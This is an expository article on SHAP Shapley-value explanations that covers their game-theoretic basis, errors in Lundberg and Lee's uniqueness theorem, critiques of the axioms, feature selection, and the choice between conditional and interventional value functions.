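# SHAP: Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value explanations of model predictions, and their use for feature selection

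## Background: dividing a prediction among features, and choosing which features to keep

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. For a single prediction, it gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), basing it on the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. Many analysts now also use SHAP to choose which features to keep, which is a different task from explaining a prediction. They average the absolute values of each feature's numbers over a dataset, rank the features by the result, and train their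 next model on only the top-ranked ones.

### Attribution and selection

A prediction model is a function that takes the values of several features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a number, such as an expected length of hospital stay. Training fits the function to past cases whose true outcome, called the target, is known. A loss, often the squared error for numerical targets, measures how far the predictions are from the target.

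Attribution means measuring how much each feature contributed to an existing model's predictions. Selection means choosing which features to use to train a model or support a scientific conclusion. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, stress that a feature can contribute a great deal and still be dispensable, because other features carry the same information. Suppose a hospital's records list body weight in both kilograms and pounds. A model may well use both columns, and a faithful attribution would then give each a share, even though only one needs to be selected.

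### The Shapley value

Attribution is easy when the model is linear. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each feature averages zero, so the average prediction is 4. For a case with $x_1 = 1/2$ and $x_2 = 1/3$, the attributions are the values of the two terms, 1 and −1. In any linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value minus its mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, regardless of the other features' values.

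In most other models the features interact, so this simple method no longer applies. Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical OR, which returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Both inputs therefore get an attribution of zero, even though they alone determine the output. Hiding features in every possible combination fixes this problem.

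The terms for dividing a prediction among features come from cooperative game theory. A coalition is a set of features treated as known while the rest are treated as missing. A value function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition. To explain one prediction, $v(S)$ is usually the expected prediction given only the features in $S$. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in value from adding $i$, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

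That number depends on which features are already there, so a single attribution needs some way of combining many marginal contributions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his solution as a random process: line the players up in random order, with all orders equally likely, and credit each player with the expected amount that he adds to those ahead of him. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders. If $P_i^{\pi}$ denotes the features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

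$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

For example, a model might predict days in hospital from two features, A and B. The expected prediction is 10 days when neither feature is known, 16 when only A is known, 12 when only B is known, and 24 when both are known. If A is learned first, it adds 6 days and B then adds 8. If B is learned first, it adds 2 and A then adds 12. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 9 for A and 5 for B. These sum to 14, the rise from 10 to 24. On their own, A and B add 6 and 2 days, so the other 6 appear only when both are known. Averaging over the two orders splits those 6 equally.

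The same rule also fixes the problem in the OR example. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result with both hidden is 3/4. Whichever input is revealed first raises it by 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

Many orders place the same set of features ahead of $i$, so the formula also has a version that sums over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(|S|)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\})-v(S)\big], \qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{s}},$$

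where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The weight $w(|S|)$ is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. It is far from uniform. With ten features, the contribution that $i$ makes on its own, to the empty coalition, has a weight of 1/10, while its contribution to any particular coalition of four has a weight of 1/1260. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, draw attention to this: what a feature does in very small or very large coalitions can weigh heavily even if nobody would want a model of that size. Cost is another difficulty. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty, so in practice most programs estimate Shapley values from a sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

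The usual justification for averaging over orders is a theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule satisfying four conditions, known as the classical axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the value of the full set of features minus the value of the empty set. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. Symmetry gives equal attributions to two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution under it is the sum of its attributions under those two.

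Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero. In the hospital example, this means subtracting 10 from all four numbers, which leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. The number of axioms also depends partly on how they are grouped. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's original list had three, with efficiency and the null player condition combined into one.

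The theorem fixes the rule for dividing a value, but the analyst still has to choose which value to divide. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, describe a "feature selection game" in which $v(S)$ is the accuracy, on test data, of a model trained on the features in $S$ alone. The Shapley values of this game divide accuracy among the features, whereas those in the hospital example divide a single prediction. Both satisfy all four axioms. As Fryer and colleagues point out, Shapley values can differ greatly depending on this choice, so satisfying the axioms does not by itself show that they suit a given purpose.

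### Why and how analysts select features

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, list three aims for feature selection: better predictions, cheaper and faster predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Their leading example is gene activity in cancer, where a dataset might hold 6,000 to 60,000 features and fewer than 100 patients. With so few patients, a model can easily fit chance patterns, and dropping features can reduce that risk. Using fewer features also means paying for fewer measurements. A biologist may also want the list of selected genes itself, as a source of targets for new drugs.

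These aims can require different sets of features. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish features that are relevant to the target from features that are useful to a predictor. Choosing the most relevant features usually gives a poor subset for prediction when many of them are redundant, and a good subset for prediction may leave out many relevant features. Such a subset suits someone designing a diagnostic test but would mislead someone looking for every gene involved in the disease.

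The standard methods fall into three families. A filter method scores features before model training, using a statistic of the data such as each feature's correlation with the target. Another common statistic, mutual information, measures dependence of any form, including nonlinear. Filters take little compute, since a basic one only scores each feature and sorts the scores. A wrapper method trains the model on different subsets of features and compares the results. Because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, wrappers search step by step rather than trying them all. For instance, they may start with no features and add the most helpful one each time (forward selection), or start with all of them and remove the least helpful (backward elimination).

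An embedded method selects features during training. The best-known example is the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients that pushes some of them to exactly zero. Other embedded methods rank features using the trained model, for example by the importance scores built into decision trees. *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature Selection* (2026) warns, however, that such scores can favour features with many distinct values.

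*KGroups* (2026), which presents a filter for biological data, rates wrappers highest for predictive performance, embedded methods second and filters lowest. Wrappers also need the most computation and filters the least. Features chosen by filters carry over best to a different model, and those chosen by wrappers carry over worst, because a wrapper tailors its choice to the model inside it. These ratings are rules of thumb, and when there are few cases, a crude ranking of features can be safer than a search through subsets. Guyon and Elisseeff note that such a ranking introduces bias but may vary much less from sample to sample.

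Selection by SHAP does not fit neatly into this scheme. *KGroups* mentions SHAP values among the tools of wrappers. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict the outcome of surgery, adds a fourth, importance-based group for methods that train a model, estimate how much each feature contributes to it, and keep the features above a threshold. Of the 92 studies that reported feature selection, 46 used wrappers, 30 filters, 25 importance-based methods and 23 embedded methods, with some studies using more than one. The review also notes that a ranking does not determine how many features to keep, so the analyst has to choose the threshold.

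### Redundancy and the Markov boundary

A feature is redundant if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known. Formally, the target is independent of the feature, conditional on the others. Correlation alone does not make a feature redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example in which two features separate two classes equally well, each with independent noise. The features are correlated across the whole dataset, but their average separates the classes better than either does alone, because averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. One of the features would be redundant only if both had the same noise.

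The Markov boundary of a target is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. For example, rainfall in the hills raises a river's level upstream, which raises its level in a town, which determines the flood damage there. If rainfall and the upstream level affect the damage only through the level in the town, they add no information about the damage once the town's level is known. The Markov boundary then contains only the level in the town.

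Zheng and Raskutti work through a chain like this, in which the first variable has variance 1 and each later one equals its predecessor plus independent noise with variance 1. The value of a coalition is the amount by which it reduces the expected squared error in predicting the last variable. Rainfall alone has a value of 1, the upstream level 2 and the level in the town 3, and a coalition's value equals the highest individual value among its members. The marginal contributions in the six possible orders are as follows.

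| Order in which features join | Rainfall | Upstream level | Level in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, upstream, town | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rainfall, town, upstream | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Upstream, rainfall, town | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Upstream, town, rainfall | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Town, rainfall, upstream | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Town, upstream, rainfall | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value (average) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Rainfall and the upstream level are both redundant, but both have positive Shapley values, because each improves the prediction in the orders where it is added before the level in the town. A test for redundancy would use only the orders in which the feature is added last, where both score zero. Zheng and Raskutti show that such a test is sound if the loss is suitable and the class of models is rich enough to contain the best possible predictor. Under those conditions, a subset predicts as well as the full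 set exactly when the target is independent of the omitted features given the subset. One can then keep each feature whose removal from the full set makes predictions worse.

This shortcut works only if the Markov boundary is unique, and exact duplicates break that condition. If weight is recorded in both kilograms and pounds, removing either column alone loses no information, so the test would discard both and lose the patient's weight.

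The positive values for rainfall and the upstream level may be appropriate. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, considers whether a feature whose regression coefficient is zero should always get a share of zero. She finds this requirement reasonable for prediction but not for causal questions, since a feature can influence the outcome entirely through other features in the model. For example, an authority planning a reservoir in the hills has good reason to care about the upstream level. But if the redundant feature were a second gauge in the town, which follows the river and influences nothing, a share of zero would seem right. The same regression equation is compatible with both situations, so the fitted model is not enough to determine which share is appropriate.

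### The Shapley value in statistics and machine learning before 2017

Statisticians were averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added before most of them connected the practice with Shapley's 1953 work. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed using this average to divide the variance explained by a linear regression among correlated features, and by Grömping's account several fields then reinvented the method under different names. Stufken recognised one of these versions as the Shapley value in 1992. Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001) derived the same method from game theory, to address the unstable coefficients and negative shares that correlated features can produce. All of this work divided up a model's fit to a whole dataset, as did an early use of the Shapley value for feature selection by Cohen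 and colleagues in 2007. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single predictions instead. They first retrained the classifier on every subset of features, but in their 2010 paper they kept one trained classifier and averaged its output over the possible values of the hidden features, sampling random orders to reduce the computation. Their later paper extended the approach to any classification or regression model and reported an experiment with 122 participants, in which the explanations appeared to improve people's understanding of a model. To make the sampling practical, they drew the values of hidden features as if all features were independent.

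## The 2017 framework and its uniqueness theorem

By 2016 researchers had several methods for explaining single predictions but little understanding of how they were related. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) argued that four of them compute or approximate the same attributions, which they named expectation Shapley values. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* renamed these SHAP values, added two more methods to the group, and presented a theorem that only one method of this kind has three desirable properties. The theorem is false as printed. Adding a fourth condition makes it true, but it still doesn't define what it means for a feature to be missing.

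### The explanation model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple function $g$ that stands in for the original model $f$ at one particular input $x$. Its inputs are binary. A vector $z'$ of $M$ zeros and ones records which features are present (1) and which are missing (0), and the explanation model is

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i.$$

Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanations have this form an additive feature attribution method. The term $\phi_i$ is the amount feature $i$ adds when it is present, and $\phi_0$ is the explanation's value when every feature is missing.

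The original model $f$ cannot take a vector of zeros and ones as input, so each method also needs a mapping $h_x$ that turns $z'$ into an input for $f$. A 1 restores the feature's value in $x$, and a 0 replaces it with something else. The vector $x'$ represents $x$ itself, so $h_x(x') = x$. For a patient with a complete record, $x'$ is all ones.

A "feature" here can also be a group of raw inputs, such as a patch of an image. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives the example of a 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white picture cut into quarters, where a 0 for a quarter turns it black. The explanation then has four attributions instead of 65,536.

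Feeding $h_x(z')$ to the model gives a number for every coalition, $f_x(z') = f(h_x(z'))$. This is the value function of the previous section in different notation. In the hospital example, where A and B had Shapley values of 9 and 5 days, the explanation model is $g(z') = 10 + 9z'_A + 5z'_B$. It correctly returns 10 days when both features are missing and 24 when both are present. But it returns 19 days instead of 16 with A alone, and 15 instead of 12 with B alone, because no additive function can reproduce an interaction exactly. Shapley values make the explanation model match the value function when all features are missing or all are present, but not necessarily for the coalitions in between.

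### How six earlier methods fit

The six methods differ in what a 0 stands for and in how they find the attributions.

| Method | What a 0 stands for | How the method finds the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word's absence from a text, or an image patch filled with the average of its neighbours | Weighted, penalised linear regression on the model's outputs for many variants of the input |
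| DeepLIFT | A reference value, chosen by the user as typical and uninformative | Rules that pass the change in output backwards through a neural network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The value zero | The same as DeepLIFT, with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero |
| Shapley regression values | The feature's exclusion from training | The Shapley formula, applied to models retrained on every subset of features |
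| Shapley sampling values | Values drawn from the training data | A sampling estimate of the Shapley formula, with no retraining |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Values drawn at random, independently of the known features | A nearly identical sampling estimate, within a broader framework |

LIME fits the definition directly, because the regression it runs has the additive form. DeepLIFT requires its attributions to add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the reference input, so setting $\phi_0$ to the reference output gives the same form. For Shapley regression values, $\phi_0$ is the prediction of a model trained with no features. Lipovetsky and Conklin had used this method to divide a regression's fit to a whole dataset among its features, and Lundberg and Lee adapt it to divide the prediction for one case.

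Methods that share this form can still give different attributions. Any list of $M + 1$ numbers, even a useless one, defines an additive explanation model. The definition matters because it specifies a class of methods in which to look for the best attributions.

### Three properties and a theorem

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* sets three requirements. Local accuracy is the condition that the explanation model matches the original at the input in question:

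$$f(x) = g(x') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i.$$

When $\phi_0$ equals the value of the empty coalition, local accuracy is the efficiency axiom of game theory. LIME does not guarantee local accuracy, because its fitted regression need not pass through the prediction being explained.

Missingness is the condition that a feature absent from the original input gets nothing:

$$x'_i = 0 \implies \phi_i = 0.$$

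Missingness applies to features absent from the input, such as a failed measurement or a word that the text does not contain. It imposes no constraint when every feature is present. The name can mislead because *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses it for the null player axiom, which concerns features that are present.

Consistency compares an old and a new model at the same input. Let $\Delta_i^{\text{old}}(S)$ and $\Delta_i^{\text{new}}(S)$ be the marginal contributions of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ under each of them. The condition is

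$$\Delta_i^{\text{new}}(S) \ge \Delta_i^{\text{old}}(S) \ \text{ for every } S \text{ without } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \phi_i^{\text{new}} \ge \phi_i^{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose the hospital retrains its model, and A now adds 8 days on its own instead of 6 but still adds 12 once B is known. Under consistency, A's attribution cannot fall. Its Shapley value rises from 9 to 10 days.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that only one additive explanation model has all three properties, and that its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values of $f_x$. The formula is the sum over coalitions from the previous section, with $f_x$ in place of $v$. The paper misprints this formula, pairing the weights for coalitions without feature $i$ with coalitions that already contain it. Van Batenburg gives an example where the values from the printed formula sum to 1 instead of 2.

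### Young's proof and the missing condition

The theorem rests on a result that the game theorist H. Peyton Young published in 1985. In the working paper behind it, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaces Shapley's additivity and null player axioms with strong monotonicity, which is another name for consistency. He proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule.

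The proof depends on the fact that, under strong monotonicity, a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must receive the same share in both.

The hospital example shows how this settles the division. Relative to the average of 10 days, A alone adds 6 days, B alone adds 2, and both together add 14. This game is the sum of three simpler ones: one that gives 6 days to any coalition containing A, one that gives 2 days to any coalition containing B, and one that gives 6 days only when both are present.

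In the last of these games alone, A and B have identical roles, so symmetry and efficiency give them 3 days each. Adding the game that pays 6 for A doesn't change B's marginal contributions, so B keeps 3, and efficiency gives A the other 9 of the 12 days. Adding the game that pays 2 for B doesn't change A's marginal contributions, so A keeps 9 and B gets the remaining 5 of the 14 days. These are the Shapley values. Young extends this kind of argument to any number of players by induction.

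The first step relied on symmetry, which is not among the three properties in Theorem 1. Lundberg and Lee listed it in 2016, alongside efficiency and monotonicity, but dropped it in 2017, saying that consistency implies it.

That is a mistake, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their rule fixes one order of the features and gives each feature its marginal contribution in that order. The contributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, and missing features get nothing. If a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same in every coalition, its contribution in the chosen order cannot fall. The rule therefore has all three properties, yet it is not the Shapley value. In van Batenburg's version, two features are worth 1 each on their own and 3 together. The fixed order gives the first feature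 1 and the second 2, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. He then proves a corrected theorem that restores symmetry, applied only to the features that are present.

The correction matters in practice because some researchers deliberately reject symmetry. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. With a fixed weighting of the orders, such a rule also has the three properties of Theorem 1. Choosing SHAP instead means deciding to treat all orders alike, a decision the 2017 theorem seemed to make unnecessary. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still makes the error. It derives uniqueness from completeness (another name for efficiency) and strong monotonicity alone, and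 concludes that anyone who wants both properties must use SHAP.

### Unique only for a given mapping

Even the corrected theorem assumes a fixed $h_x$, as Lundberg and Lee state, so it does not determine the values of the coalitions. For each coalition's value, Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the known features, and approximated it in several ways.

Suppose we fill in B differently, and the expected stay with only A known rises from 16 days to 20 while the other three numbers stay the same. A's Shapley value becomes 11 and B's becomes 3. The model, the patient and the prediction are unchanged, and both divisions satisfy every axiom.

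The theorem still excludes other ways of dividing the same coalition values, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. But if two SHAP programs give different results because they fill in missing features differently, an analyst cannot use the theorem to choose between them. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, therefore regard the value function as the most important choice in feature attribution, and note that no rule of division can correct a bad value function.

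### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP values agree with human judgement. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the output of a simple function among its inputs. They compared the most common answer with the attributions from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT.

In the first study, 30 people had to explain a sickness score of 2. The score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Each symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.

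In the second, 52 people read about three men who answered questions and together earned money according to the best individual score. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4 alone, so the Shapley value splits that sum equally between them. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

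*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* reports much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other two methods. However, the first study is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular. The two symptoms have identical roles, so any rule that treats equals equally and distributes the whole score gives 1 and 1. The second study better distinguishes the Shapley value from other rules, because giving all $5 to the best scorer would also have distributed the whole amount.

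Both cases avoid the hardest problem, which is deciding what a missing input means, because "no fever" and "no correct answers" are obvious choices. The participants also knew the whole function, whereas people usually want explanations of models they do not understand. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on that use, in which Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

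A conference reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* objected that its examples favoured SHAP, and suggested one that might not. In the reviewer's example, part of an image-recognition network outputs zero unless the image matches a certain pattern well enough. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP may assign positive values to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest.

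In a two-pixel version, the output is 1 if both pixels match and 0 otherwise, and each pixel matches half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 1/4. If the first pixel matches and the second does not, their SHAP values are +1/8 and −3/8. These values correctly account for the output being 1/4 below average, but a person who asks why the detector output 0 may not have that average in mind. The reviewer later accepted the revisions, but the example still shows that whether SHAP values agree with intuition depends on the comparison people make.

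### Are these the right axioms?

A uniqueness theorem supports a method only to the extent that its conditions are desirable. Efficiency is easy to justify. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) defends it as a guarantee that the attributions add up exactly to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The paper defends additivity because it keeps explanations consistent when several predictive contributions are summed. Additivity is useful for a model that averages many decision trees, since one can explain each tree and average the results.

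Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend axioms more generally. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be proved without reference to any dataset, so axioms can be used to identify which assumption lies behind a disagreement between two methods. This is a good reason to compare methods by their axioms, but it does not favour Shapley's list over any other. Il Idrissi and colleagues think that only efficiency really matters for explaining predictions, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study. Many rules satisfy efficiency, including every weighted average over orders.

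Kumar and colleagues criticize the additivity axiom. Without it, a rule that gives zero to the features that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest would satisfy the other axioms. This rule would ignore the size of the coefficients in a linear model, so they accept that additivity is needed there. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-additive models.

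Their example is a model that multiplies its features, $f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so every coalition except the full set has a value of zero. Every feature therefore gets the same Shapley value, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. If three features have the values 10, 0.1 and 2, the product is 2 and each gets 2/3. Yet raising the first feature by 1 increases the output by 0.2, while raising the second by 1 increases it by 20.

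Symmetry and efficiency force this equal split even without additivity, because all the features have the same marginal contributions. The split is defensible as a way to divide credit, since no feature has any effect here unless all the others are known. It is a poor guide to which feature to change, and a user cannot tell from the axioms which of these two purposes the values serve.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt additivity in another sense. They see no reason why the importance of separate features should add up to a total, especially when features interact. This is an objection to efficiency, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the objection to correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why importance should depend on every subset of features, when most subsets predict badly. Finally,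 they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another matters ten times as much.

Their target is the importance of features across a whole population, where the quantity to divide is prediction error. For a single prediction, requiring the scores to add up is easier to justify, because there is a definite gap to account for. The units are also clear, since A's 9 in the hospital example means 9 days. But A adds 6 days if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so 9 is an average and not the amount A adds in either order.

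Verdinelli and Wasserman propose axioms of their own. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it, it should not be affected by correlation with other features, and in a linear model it should equal the feature's squared coefficient. The Shapley value fails the first two. Measures that meet all three are harder to estimate reliably, and they recommend a modified version of a simpler measure, the increase in prediction error from leaving the feature out. Different axioms can therefore lead to different measures of importance.

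Efficiency can also encourage users to read too much into the attributions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is +2. This is the maximum score, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but the positive SHAP value might lead that person to try raising $x$ further.

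*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks typically are, the attributions at an input cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases nearby. This is because attributions also depend on how the model behaves far from that input, so models with opposite local behaviour can have identical attributions. The result does not cover settings such as linear models, where attributions do reveal the coefficients. For questions about what would happen if a feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend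 changing the feature and rerunning the model, for as many values as needed.

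## What it means for a feature to be missing

Most models cannot run with an input absent. A formula that predicts a hospital stay from age and blood pressure returns nothing when the age is blank. To value a coalition without age, SHAP therefore fills in an age many times and averages the model's outputs. Researchers disagree about which values to fill in, and when features are correlated, the choice can determine whether a feature gets half the credit or none.

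### From a missing input to an average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* begins with the model's expected output given the known features, and then simplifies it twice. Let $x_S$ be the values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing features, treated as random. The three versions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{cond}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S],\\
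v_{\text{int}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],\\
v_{\text{mean}}(S) &= f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]).
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditional expectation, $v_{\text{cond}}$, averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. If an 80-year-old patient's blood pressure is missing, it fills in the blood pressures of other 80-year-olds. The interventional expectation, $v_{\text{int}}$, also called the marginal expectation, fills in the blood pressures of patients of all ages. The two agree if the features are independent. $v_{\text{mean}}$ needs less computation because it sets each missing feature to its average and runs the model only once per coalition. For a linear model, this gives the same result as $v_{\text{int}}$.

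For other models, $v_{\text{mean}}$ can be wrong even when no feature is known. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two inputs, which are both 0 in half of the cases and both 1 in the other half. The average output is 1/2, but the output for the average inputs is 1/4. For a case where both inputs are 1, the attributions would add up to 3/4 instead of 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee's software mostly computed the interventional expectation, as an approximation to the conditional one. The approximation has since become a rival definition.

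### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a model returns its first input and ignores its second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two inputs are always equal. Both are 2 for the prediction being explained and 0 on average.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| Value with only $x_1$ known | 2 | 2 |
| Value with only $x_2$ known | 2 | 0 |
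| Value with both known | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of $x_1$** | 1 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of $x_2$** | 1 | 0 |

The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The first input, $x_1$, is always 2 when $x_2 = 2$, so the conditional expectation is 2. The interventional expectation does not account for this dependence and keeps $x_1$ at its average of 0.

Someone selecting features by the interventional values would keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$, and a model retrained on $x_1$ alone would predict just as well. But these values don't show that $x_2$ is unrelated to the target, because training could equally have produced $f = x_2$. That model makes the same prediction for every real case, but its interventional values are 0 and 2.

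The conditional values are 1 and 1 for both models. An analyst who keeps every feature with a sizeable value would keep both inputs, though one is enough. The analyst also can't tell from the equal values that one input is redundant. A model that adds two independent features, each 1 above its average, also has SHAP values of 1 and 1, but dropping either of those features would lose information.

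### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional expectation was the right definition all along. They distinguish a feature in the world, such as a patient's actual blood pressure, from the number that someone enters into the model. In the world, blood pressure tends to rise with age. In the computer, typing in a different age leaves the blood pressure entry as it was. To measure what an input does to the output, one should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others alone. Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions marks such an intervention with the operator $do$:

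$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is $v_{\text{int}}$. The argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect each other in the world, because its only causal premise is that a model's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider attempts to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation misguided.

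Sundararajan and Najmi mainly object that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, like $x_2$ above. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom concerns the coalition values, and adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the conditional value from 0 to 2. They therefore propose a condition on the model itself, which they call Dummy: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, its attribution must be zero. Interventional SHAP meets this condition, unlike conditional SHAP. In their test on data from 442 diabetes patients, a lasso model used three of ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave nonzero values to the other seven.

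Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The obvious method averages the model's output over training cases that match the known values exactly. With continuous measurements, hardly any two patients match, so the first feature in an order identifies the patient and gets the whole difference between that patient's prediction and the average. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

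Janzing and colleagues' argument concerns the effect of changing a model's input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead considers the effect of changing a feature in the world, where a change in a cause also changes its effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the twin example, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attributions are 2 and 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 2 also changes $x_1$ to 2, and the attributions are 1 and 1. This version counts indirect influence, but the analyst has to know which feature causes which.

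### The case for modelling dependence

Filling in missing values without regard to the known ones creates combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The training data contained no such cases, so training did not constrain the model's output for them. Interventional SHAP still averages these outputs with the rest.

In the twin example, the model $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ gives the same predictions as $f = x_1$ for all real cases, because the extra term is always zero. But its interventional SHAP values are 22 and −20 instead of 2 and 0, while its conditional values are still 1 and 1. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that whenever the features obey some constraint, many different formulas agree on all realistic inputs, and interventional SHAP can explain each of them differently.

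A developer could exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. The new model's interventional SHAP value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models.

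Sundararajan and Najmi raise the opposite fairness concern, that conditional SHAP could make a model appear to use a feature it ignores. Whether either result is an error depends on what the auditor is checking. If the rule is that the model must not read a person's sex, zero is the correct value. If the rule is that the model must not treat men and women differently through other features, a zero may be false reassurance, though a nonzero conditional value does not prove unfair treatment.

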